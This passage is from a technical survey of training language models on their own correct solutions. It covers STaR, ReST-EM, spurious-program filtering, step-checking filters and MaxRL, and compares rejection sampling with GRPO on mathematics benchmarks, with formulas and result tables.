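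Brun and Sun's guarantee also allows slow convergence. In tasks with many steps, the number of rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows at most like $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $p$ depends on the task and can be arbitrarily large. They leave open how many episodes a version that learns from samples would need. Russo suggests collecting data with a more exploratory policy than the one being trained, which would keep rare actions in the batches.

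## Language models trained on their own correct solutions

When a language model works on a math problem, its episode is the solution it writes, and the usual success filter compares only the final answer with an answer key. The environment adds no randomness here, as Russo notes, but the model may guess correctly or make two mistakes that cancel out, and the filter will still keep the solution. Fine-tuning on that solution then makes its faulty steps more likely along with its good ones.

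### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a handful of example questions with written-out reasoning. Their Self-Taught Reasoner repeats four steps:

1. The model writes one solution to each training question, always choosing the most probable next word.
2. The filter keeps the solutions that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes a solution leading to it. The successful ones join the training data without the hint, as if the model had solved the question alone.
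4. The original model, not the latest one, is the starting point for fine-tuning on everything kept. The resulting model begins the next round.

Without the third step, the model learns nothing from questions it fails, and progress ends when it stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on CommonsenseQA, which has everyday-knowledge questions with five answer options, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

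| Test | Examples in the prompt only | Fine-tuned on answers alone | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger. On addition of numbers with up to five digits, it reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without written reasoning.

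Hints helped on CommonsenseQA but made little difference on GSM8K, and they can lead to bad reasoning. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' examples, a man is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model's rationale was that people wait for flights at an airport, but its answer was "train station", the hinted option. STaR is still used as a baseline. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), it often makes a model's confidence a much less reliable guide to its accuracy.

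### ReST-EM and the round where gains stopped

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, dropped the hints because preliminary experiments with them produced many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning. Their method, ReST-EM, samples many solutions to each problem instead. The name refers to expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the solution that leads to success. If $x$ is the problem, $y$ a solution and $O = 1$ the event of success, then for any distribution $q$ over solutions,

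$$\log p(O=1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(O=1 \mid x, y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_\theta\big),$$

where the last term measures how far $q$ is from the model's own distribution $p_\theta$. The procedure raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps:

- **E-step:** hold the model fixed and find the best $q$, which is proportional to $p(O=1 \mid x,y)\,p_\theta(y \mid x)$. When solutions are simply right or wrong, this is the model's own distribution restricted to correct solutions. Sampling solutions and discarding the wrong ones draws from it.
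- **M-step:** hold $q$ fixed and train the model to match it, which amounts to fine-tuning on the solutions that remain.

If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, the E-step divides the probability of each correct solution by 0.3 and sets the probability of each incorrect one to zero. This is the same $\pi Q/V$ update, applied to whole solutions.

Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH, which has 7,500 training problems from mathematics competitions, and on 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions per math problem or 64 per programming problem, and the researchers kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem for training. As in STaR, they fine-tuned the base model in each round instead of the model from the previous round.

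Test accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points on both sets. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made the model worse. On MATH, the larger model reached 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped slightly more than collecting extra data at the start. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising at a steady rate, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has only a third as many problems as MATH.

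The model also learned more from its own solutions than from human ones, even when both sets had one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so questions. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because its own solutions are closer to what it would normally write.

### How many guesses pass the filter

Suppose a model solves 20% of questions soundly and guesses on the rest. If a guess is right with probability $g$, the unsound share of the solutions that pass a final-answer filter is

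$$\frac{0.8\,g}{0.2 + 0.8\,g}.$$

| Type of question | Chance of guessing right | Solutions that pass | Unsound share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| Four options | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Open answer | 1% | 20.8% | 4% |

GPT-J's starting score on CommonsenseQA is consistent with this. A model that could solve 21% of the questions and picked at random among five options on the rest would score about 37%, and 43% of its correct solutions would be guesses.

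STaR nevertheless doubled the score, partly because a guess that passes the filter still contains the right answer, which teaches the model something about which option to choose even when the reasoning before it is worthless. Fine-tuning on answers alone reached 60%. The reasoning seems to have helped as well, since STaR without hints scored 9 points higher than that while training on less of the data. In a small study, 20 crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's explanations above the untrained model's on questions that both had answered correctly. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that questions with only two options yield many poor explanations, and leave open how to filter these out.

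Further rounds of training can lower or raise the share of solutions with unsound reasoning. If a model reasons soundly on a four-option question half the time and guesses otherwise, the filter keeps all of the sound solutions and a quarter of the guesses. When each round trains the model to reproduce the mix of kept solutions exactly, the share of sound solutions rises from 50% to 80% after one round and to 94% after a second.

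When the model can only guess at a question, it produces no sound solution that could replace a lucky guess. Suppose the model in the four-option example writes one solution per question and afterwards remembers every answer it was trained on. In the second round, the filter keeps solutions to the 20% of questions the model solves soundly, the 20% it guessed correctly before, and another 15% it guesses correctly this time. This raises the unsound share of the kept solutions from 50% to 64%. Accuracy on the training questions rises, but the model does not get better at new ones.

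### Spurious programs

Researchers in *semantic parsing*, which translates sentences into small programs, had already faced this problem. The training data often contains only the correct output for each sentence, so the parser has to find a program that produces it. A *spurious program* produces the right output but does not match the sentence's meaning.

Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, give the example of a sentence in which a man with a yellow hat moves to the left of a woman in blue. A program that moves the person in a red shirt to position 1 produces the correct final scene, because the man happens to be wearing red and position 1 is to the left of the woman. A parser that learns from this program will associate "yellow hat" with red shirts. In their data, an average of at least 1,600 programs per example produced the correct output, and almost all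 of them were spurious.

Spurious programs are often shorter than the correct one, so an untrained parser finds them first. Training then makes them more likely, so the parser finds them even more often. If a spurious program is 100 times as likely as the correct one, it receives about 99% of the gradient, although both earn the same reward. Guu and colleagues reduced this advantage by raising each program's weight to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0$, all successful programs found for an example count equally. They also added randomness to the search. On their hardest set of tasks, accuracy after five instructions was 46.2%, compared with 33.9% for REINFORCE and 32.5% for the standard likelihood method.

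Even with equal weights, spurious programs heavily outnumber the correct one within each example. Guu and colleagues explain that averaging over many examples helps. For example, the correct programs for sentences that mention a yellow hat will all refer to yellow hats, while the spurious programs follow no consistent pattern, so their effects tend to cancel.

Two methods from 2018 kept successful programs in a memory buffer, much like SIL's. *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of them, priority queue training, which stores the $K$ highest-scoring programs found so far and trains a network to reproduce them, with an entropy bonus to keep it exploring. It found working programs in a minimal programming language more reliably than policy gradients or a genetic algorithm. The goal was to find one good program per task,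 so the network didn't have to generalize to new tasks.

Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, needed a parser that could answer new questions. They warn that imitating everything in the buffer equally teaches spurious programs, such as computing 2 + 2 for "what is two times two". Their method, MAPO, splits the policy gradient into two parts:

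$$\nabla J = \pi_B\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{inside}}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big] + (1-\pi_B)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big],$$

where $\pi_B$ is the total probability that the current policy gives to the programs in the buffer. Each stored program counts in proportion to its current probability, so one that the parser has come to consider unlikely has little influence. Early in training, MAPO sets a minimum for $\pi_B$ so that the parser doesn't forget rare successes.

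On questions about Wikipedia tables, MAPO scored 42.3% on the development set, compared with 36.8% for imitating all stored programs equally and less than 10% for REINFORCE without a buffer. Guu and colleagues, by contrast, gained from more equal weights, though the best value of $\beta$ differed between their tasks. They suggest that equal weights help early on, when the parser's probabilities are unreliable, but hurt later.

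### Unsound reasoning in recent models

The mathematical equivalent of a spurious program is a *false positive*, a solution with a correct answer but flawed reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step. They found false positives across models, difficulty levels and sampling methods, and neither tree search nor using a reward model to pick the best of many solutions solved the problem. Pass@k was especially misleading, because each additional attempt is another chance to reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

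In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified the false positives, or correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model was trained using PPO with a reward for correct final answers, so the problem also occurs with methods that don't copy successful solutions.

| Type of flaw | Example | Cases |
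|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing three values of $n$ and assuming the rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle steps | The correct value appears without a derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
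| Errors that don't matter | Finding $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x\rvert$ | 15 |

These flaws vary in seriousness. Cancelling the sixes gives the wrong answer for almost all other fractions, while forgetting to check for zero is often harmless. This makes it hard to compare rates from different papers. Wang and colleagues, for example, let their annotators ignore small errors that did not affect the answer.

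Miracle steps probably come partly from memory. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely ones for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Answers on AIME, one of these benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6% of the time. The model's 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps, and for 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. This is a correlation, as Mang and colleagues note, and other shortcuts may contribute.

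They also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. Among correct answers, the false positive rate was 14% for GPT-5 (4 of 29), 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 42% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 48% for o4-mini. These questions were chosen for their tendency to produce false positives, so the rates on ordinary questions should be lower.

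### Checking the steps

In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own solutions for five rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem and was trained on the ones that passed a filter. The strictest filter required a correct answer and three further checks by a program, which recalculated the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed value without explanation, and rejected impossible results such as a negative number of people.

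The model started at 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500, a harder set that it did not train on:

| Solutions used for training | GSM8K, round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | MATH-500, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Those matching the model's most common answer | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Those with the correct answer | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 46.2% |
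| Those with the correct answer that pass the checks | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 51.2% |

With the answer-only filter, accuracy leveled off after the second round but did not collapse. When the filter also included step checks, which rejected 34% of the solutions with correct answers, accuracy kept improving. The share of correct-answer solutions that passed the checks also rose over the rounds. Under answer-only filtering that share stayed flat or drifted down, so repeated rounds did not reduce unsound reasoning in this experiment.

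The 34% is only a rough measure of unsound reasoning. A solution could pass with up to a fifth of its recognizable arithmetic wrong, and the 22% of correct solutions with no recognizable arithmetic passed that check automatically. The program may also reject a sound solution that uses one word for two things, because it tracks quantities by matching words. The rising pass rate is partly circular as evidence of better reasoning, because the model was training on text that satisfied the same checks. The results on MATH-500 are better evidence that its reasoning improved.

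Checks of this kind suit word problems with simple arithmetic. For competition problems, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a grading rubric for each problem and trained a small model to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. They used the score as the PPO reward rather than as a filter. The chance that at least one of 1,024 solutions to an AIME problem was both correct and sound rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell by 71%. Errors that don't affect the answer became more common, probably because the solutions were longer and more detailed.

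Of the correct-answer solutions that the grader gave full marks, 17.6% were still false positives. But it detected flawed solutions better than the alternatives did. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flawed solutions caught with the share of warnings that are right, was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for an existing model that scores individual steps.

### Asking for more than one success

A simpler remedy is to keep a solution only if the model answers the same question correctly several times. In the four-option example, requiring two independent correct answers cuts the share of unsound solutions from 50% to 20%, and requiring three cuts it to 6%.

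In semantic parsing, a program can be tested on several inputs, which makes it less likely to pass by luck. In one dataset, each sentence comes with four images, and the parser must determine whether the sentence is true of each. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) counts a program as successful only if it is right about all four, which reduces the chance of a lucky pass from 1/2 to 1/16. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) runs every candidate program on a variety of inputs and discards those that behave differently from the majority, which improved existing parsers on two benchmarks. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021) instead compares related sentences and encourages the parser to translate the phrases they share in the same way.

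Written solutions are harder to test this way because each applies to only one problem. Sampling again doesn't help if the model has memorized the answer, since it will succeed every time, whatever reasoning it writes before the answer. Zhang's majority filter has a similar weakness. It kept 80% of all solutions, slightly more than filtering with the answer key, and led to about the same plateau on GSM8K. Changing the numbers in a problem and checking whether the same method still works would be a closer equivalent of the four images.

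### Balancing easy and hard problems

A correctness filter also changes which problems the model trains on. If the model attempts each problem eight times, one that it solves 90% of the time contributes about seven solutions, while one that it solves 5% of the time usually contributes none. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* that this departs from expectation-maximization, which gives every problem the same weight. Their method estimates how often the model solves each problem and how strongly its solutions affect the gradient, then uses both estimates to divide the sampling budget among problems. Training converged two to four times as fast as with equal sampling and reached higher final accuracy.

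*Hint Tuning* (2026) provides evidence that discarded attempts at hard problems are useful for training. Only 421 of the 1,000 collected solutions had correct answers, and keeping only those removed mostly long, exploratory work on difficult problems. Models trained on the full set learned to adjust the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the problem, which models trained only on the correct solutions largely failed to do. The full set was also more than twice as large, which may explain part of the difference.

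However, giving hard problems more weight also gives more weight to lucky guesses. Suppose the model from the earlier example writes 32 solutions to each open-answer question. It always solves the same 20% of questions soundly, and each guess on the others has a 1% chance of being right. If all correct solutions are used for training, 4% of them are unsound. With ReST-EM's limit of 10 per question, 11% are unsound. With a limit of one, 52% are, because the model guesses right at least once on 27% of the questions it can't solve. A method that covers the problems more evenly therefore depends more on a filter that checks the reasoning.

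## Rejection sampling compared with GRPO on mathematics problems

STaR and ReST-EM discard every wrong solution, whereas GRPO also learns from them. With an answer key, researchers can compare the two approaches on the same model and mathematics problems. In some experiments, they finish within one percentage point of each other, and in others GRPO leads by about ten. The results depend heavily on how often the model writes new solutions during training and how much weight the hard problems get.

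### One step on fresh solutions

Rejection sampling and REINFORCE start out in the same direction, as Russo shows in a short proof. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that wrote the solutions, let $R$ be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\rho$ be the success rate. The cloning loss is an average over correct solutions only. Since wrong solutions have $R = 0$, the same average can run over all solutions, divided by the success rate:

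$$\ell(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\Big|\,R=1\Big] = -\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[R\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Before the first update, the policy in training is still $\pi_0$, and the downhill direction of this loss is

$$-\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[R\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\nabla_\theta\, \rho.$$

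The last expectation is the REINFORCE gradient with no baseline. If the model solves 20% of its problems, the cloning step is five times as long as the REINFORCE step at the same learning rate, but in the same direction.

Giving wrong solutions a negative weight doesn't change this direction either. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average gradient is $2\nabla\rho$, because subtracting a constant from every reward has no effect on average. On fresh data, negative weights therefore matter only through sampling noise.

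The methods give different results when training takes several steps on the same data. In the maze, two thirds of the first round's successes went left at the junction, so an agent that keeps training on them ends up turning left 67% of the time. If it had already reached 80%, training on the old successes would bring it back down toward 67%. REINFORCE, with new episodes for each step, would continue toward 100%.

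Russo doesn't regard this as a flaw. Writing and checking new solutions often takes far more compute than extra training steps, and the old successes are exactly the right data for reaching the 67% target. PPO and GRPO instead use probability ratios and clipping to correct for reused data being slightly out of date.

When data is reused, wrong solutions also affect stability. The cloning loss reaches a minimum when the policy matches the successes, but lowering the probability of a wrong solution has no such end point, because its log-probability can fall indefinitely. Training on failures therefore depends more on fresh data, clipping or small weights to stay stable.

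### How much a hard problem counts

When the training set has many problems, the factor $1/\rho$ affects how much each problem counts as well as the step length. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to each of two problems and gets 50 right on the first and one right on the second. If training pools all the correct solutions, the harder problem supplies one example out of 51, but if training first averages them within each problem, that one solution counts as much as the other 50 together.

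Pooling follows the gradient of the average success rate $p$, like REINFORCE. Averaging within each problem applies the identity above to each problem separately, which gives $\nabla p / p$, the gradient of $\log p$. A problem with $p = 0.01$ has a weight of 100, compared with 2 for a problem with $p = 0.5$.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO lies between the two. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes it follow the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which gives each problem a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$:

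| Success rate on the problem | Pooled solutions, REINFORCE | GRPO, large groups | Average per problem, 16 solutions | Average per problem, unlimited solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 15 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Only the ratios within a column matter. GRPO gives equal weight to a problem the model almost always solves and one it almost never solves. With 16 solutions per problem, the hard problem's weight is 15 instead of 100, because the model usually fails all 16 attempts, in which case the problem contributes nothing.

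Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these weightings over plain $p$. They all have the same best policy on a single problem, and also on a larger set if the model is flexible enough to solve every problem in it. The weighting matters when limited model capacity or training forces a trade-off between problems.

### MaxRL

Tajwar and colleagues (2026) argue for $\log p$ in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, because it is what ordinary supervised learning maximizes when it can calculate the probability of the right answer directly. They expand its gradient in terms of pass@k:

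$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k.$$

REINFORCE keeps only the first term. Since pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, the $k$-th term equals $(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$. The first term is half of the total for a problem with $p = 0.5$ but only 1% for a problem with $p = 0.01$, so REINFORCE leaves out nearly all of the weight that $\log p$ would give to the harder problem.

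Tajwar and colleagues prove that averaging the correct solutions among $N$ attempts gives the first $N$ terms of the sum, without bias. More attempts per problem therefore bring training closer to $\log p$, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce the noise. Their method, MaxRL, also subtracts a baseline, so each solution has an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\bar r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the share of correct solutions in the group. With two correct solutions out of eight, the correct ones get +3 and the wrong ones −1, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. MaxRL therefore does use wrong solutions, but mainly to reduce noise.

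Researchers compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, which subtracts an average reward but doesn't rescale the result. All methods used fresh data. In the first test, a small network learned to solve mazes drawn from a supply of a million, and each method ran for the same number of training steps. MaxRL with 16 attempts per maze did better than GRPO with 128, and MaxRL with 4 did better than RLOO with 128.

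The second test trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly, but it overtook them after about 30 passes and kept improving. GRPO and RLOO also lost much of their pass@k as training went on, while MaxRL's pass@k stayed above the untrained model's for much of the run.

The final experiment trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 solutions per problem and 1,000 steps for each method. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. For large $k$, its pass@k exceeded both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to pick out correct solutions, MaxRL needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same coverage.

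These tests score only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a correct solution. Extra weight on hard problems therefore also goes to lucky guesses, as it does with ReST-EM's limit on solutions per problem. The extra weight is useful only to the extent that the rare solutions with correct answers also have sound reasoning.

Rare successes also make the updates noisy. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies weights of the form $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 0$ corresponds to ordinary reinforcement learning and $\gamma = 1$ to maximizing $\log p$. At $\gamma = 1$, a group with one correct solution out of 32 produces an update on the same scale as a group with 32 correct ones, although its direction depends on a single example. Zheng shows mathematically that the best $\gamma$ depends on this noise, on how easily training can change each problem's success rate and on whether the goal is pass@1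 or pass@k, so a value below 1 can be better.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to rewards that aren't simply right or wrong. Its method, TailRL, maximizes the log-probability of exceeding a reward threshold, averaged equally over all thresholds between 0 and 1. On a code optimization task, GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the input program, while TailRL found speedups, reaching a factor of 7.7 for the best of 1,024 attempts.

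TailRL assumes that the same output always gets the same reward. If rewards also depended on chance, it would favor actions that sometimes get a high reward by luck. In the lottery from the section on SIL, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, TailRL's objective is highest when the agent chooses the losing gamble 96% of the time. The agent would then average about 1.2 per play instead of a guaranteed 5.

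### RAFT, RAFT++ and GRPO on the same problems

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known direct comparison in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. RAFT, their version of rejection sampling, fine-tunes the latest model in every round, whereas STaR and ReST-EM restart from the original model. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems. RAFT and GRPO both used 1,024 problems per iteration, four solutions per problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens per solution. Xiong and colleagues tuned each algorithm to its best performance. The scores are averages over three benchmarks, with 16 solutions per test problem:

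| Method | Trains on wrong solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on one model and 0.8 on the other, and it beat both PPO and Reinforce. Adding the probability ratio to RAFT improved results only with clipping. Without clipping, the ratio made results worse, probably because a few very large ratios caused extreme updates.

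RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed markedly after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Policy entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ on both models, and learning slowed once entropy had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues think the model had stopped generating different lines of reasoning, so it found few new solutions to learn from.

The researchers tested whether low entropy causes the plateau by raising only the upper clipping limit. Clipping normally stops the update once a word's probability has risen by 20% on one batch. Raising that limit to 28% lets rare words become more likely faster. On the Llama model, this kept entropy more stable, and RAFT++ did better late in training. Low entropy therefore seems to cause at least part of the plateau, and training on wrong solutions isn't the only way to prevent it.

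A further experiment on the Llama model tested why GRPO does better than Reinforce, which here gives +1 to a correct solution and −1 to a wrong one. Removing problems with no correct solution from each batch produced the largest gain in training reward, while removing problems with only correct solutions helped little. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, made almost no difference. Reinforce-Rej in the table removes both kinds of problem and does as well as GRPO.

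If all four solutions to a problem are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of each one without indicating what would be better. GRPO gives them an advantage of zero, and RAFT has no correct solution to train on, so both skip the problem. This may be why RAFT++ can beat Reinforce while using less information.

One result doesn't fit this explanation well. When every solution to a problem fails, subtracting the group's mean reward also gives each one a weight of zero, but Reinforce with this change alone didn't earn more reward and moved further from the original model. Skipping these problems clearly helped in these runs, but the reason is less certain.

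### Training on only right or only wrong solutions

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested one version of training that only raises the probability of correct solutions and another that only lowers the probability of wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 problems in MATH, with eight solutions per problem. The problems, batch size and learning rate were the same, but each one-sided version used only part of every batch. They also tested a weighted version with a reward of +0.1 for correct solutions and −1 for wrong ones.

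| Method | MATH, pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2% | 88.4% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 89.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Weighted | 76.6% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

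Training on correct solutions alone raised pass@1 on MATH by 11 points but lowered pass@256 by almost 6. Training on wrong solutions alone raised pass@1 slightly more and did not change pass@256. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the pass@256 differences on it amount to one to four problems.

Entropy followed the same pattern. It dropped quickly when the model trained only on correct solutions, stayed close to the base model's level when it trained only on wrong ones, and ended up in between with PPO and GRPO.

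Zhu and colleagues explain this by how one update changes the scores of the possible next words. Suppose three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the model picks the first. If the solution turns out to be correct, the update raises the first word's score and lowers the other two, even if they would also have led to a correct solution. If the solution is wrong, the update lowers the first word's score and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities, 3 to 1, so the model shifts toward the alternatives that were already likely.

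With exact averages, the two versions would be identical, because any probability that correct solutions gain is probability that wrong ones lose. The difference must therefore come from sampling. Suppose a model always solves a certain problem, using method A half the time and method B the other half. In a batch of eight solutions, five might use A. A model that copies this batch exactly will then use A 62.5% of the time, and nothing in the training moves it back toward an even split. Over ten such rounds, the chance that two solutions use different methods falls from 50% to 13% on average. Because all eight solutions are correct, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, and training on wrong solutions has no examples to use, so neither would change the mix.

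Training on correct solutions did even worse on Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained and tested with its long-reasoning "thinking" mode turned off. GRPO and training on wrong solutions raised pass@1 on MATH to about 94%, nearly the level of the thinking mode. Training on correct solutions brought no improvement, perhaps because it reinforced the short reasoning the model already used.

### Tests on other models and tasks

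Later work confirms the effect on entropy but not the claim that wrong solutions are enough. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the experiment on three models, with eight solutions per problem and 300 training steps. They used DAPO for comparison, a variant of GRPO that skips problems whose solutions are all correct or all wrong and loosens the clipping range as described above.

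Training on only correct solutions and training on only wrong solutions each improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but less than DAPO did. Training on only wrong solutions did match DAPO's pass@32. On a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, both methods made the model worse.

Qwen3-8B-Base failed in two ways. When it was trained only on correct solutions, its reward fell sharply and then recovered, because the model had learned to guess the answer directly instead of reasoning step by step. The filter kept the guesses that happened to be right, and training on them made the model guess more often. Exact updates would favor guessing only if it succeeded more often than reasoning, so sampling noise or slightly outdated data may have contributed. When it was trained only on wrong solutions, the model never improved steadily and eventually produced garbled text. Each update moved probability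 from likely words to others, and over time irrelevant words became too probable.

Tang and colleagues got the best results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving correct solutions half the weight of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues' weighted method also beat DAPO on all three models, by about one point on average over five benchmarks. Emphasizing wrong solutions therefore seems to help a little, as long as the model also learns from correct ones.

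Giving too much weight to wrong solutions can make training unstable. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports two runs with identical settings that gave wrong solutions most of the weight. One stayed fairly stable, while the other collapsed after about 78 steps, and the number of problems it couldn't solve at all kept rising.

Outside mathematics, *EAPO* (2026) finds the same effects on entropy when Qwen3-8B learns to answer open-ended questions. Correct samples also made its answers shorter, and wrong ones made them longer. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge code. At every size, a method that used wrong samples but only partly fresh data beat RAFT, which used fresh data but no wrong samples. Fresh data mattered less for larger models. The gap between RAFT and fine-tuning on a fixed set of correct samples shrank from 13.6% for the smallest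 model to 8.6% for the largest.

Learning from wrong solutions doesn't fully protect a model's coverage either. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines standard reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. With eight solutions per problem, the training signal comes mostly from problems the model already solves at least about one time in eight. Pass@256 on those problems is already nearly 100%, so more training can make the model more consistent but can't extend the range of problems it can solve. Stopping earlier would have kept most of the accuracy and more of the coverage.

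### Solutions drawn once from the base model

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap than Xiong and colleagues did. Each problem in Chaudhry's synthetic task gives a range of whole numbers, a few rules for filtering and changing them, and a final operation such as a sum or a median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on at most 100 of these problems, with three runs per method, and registered the main predictions before training.

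Rejection sampling used 192 solutions per problem, all written by the base model before training. GRPO wrote new solutions at each of its 300 steps. The base model solved 67.3% of the test problems:

| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy problems | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 problems of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| 73 problems that the base model solved in 1 to 7 of 8 attempts | 66.9% | 77.8% |

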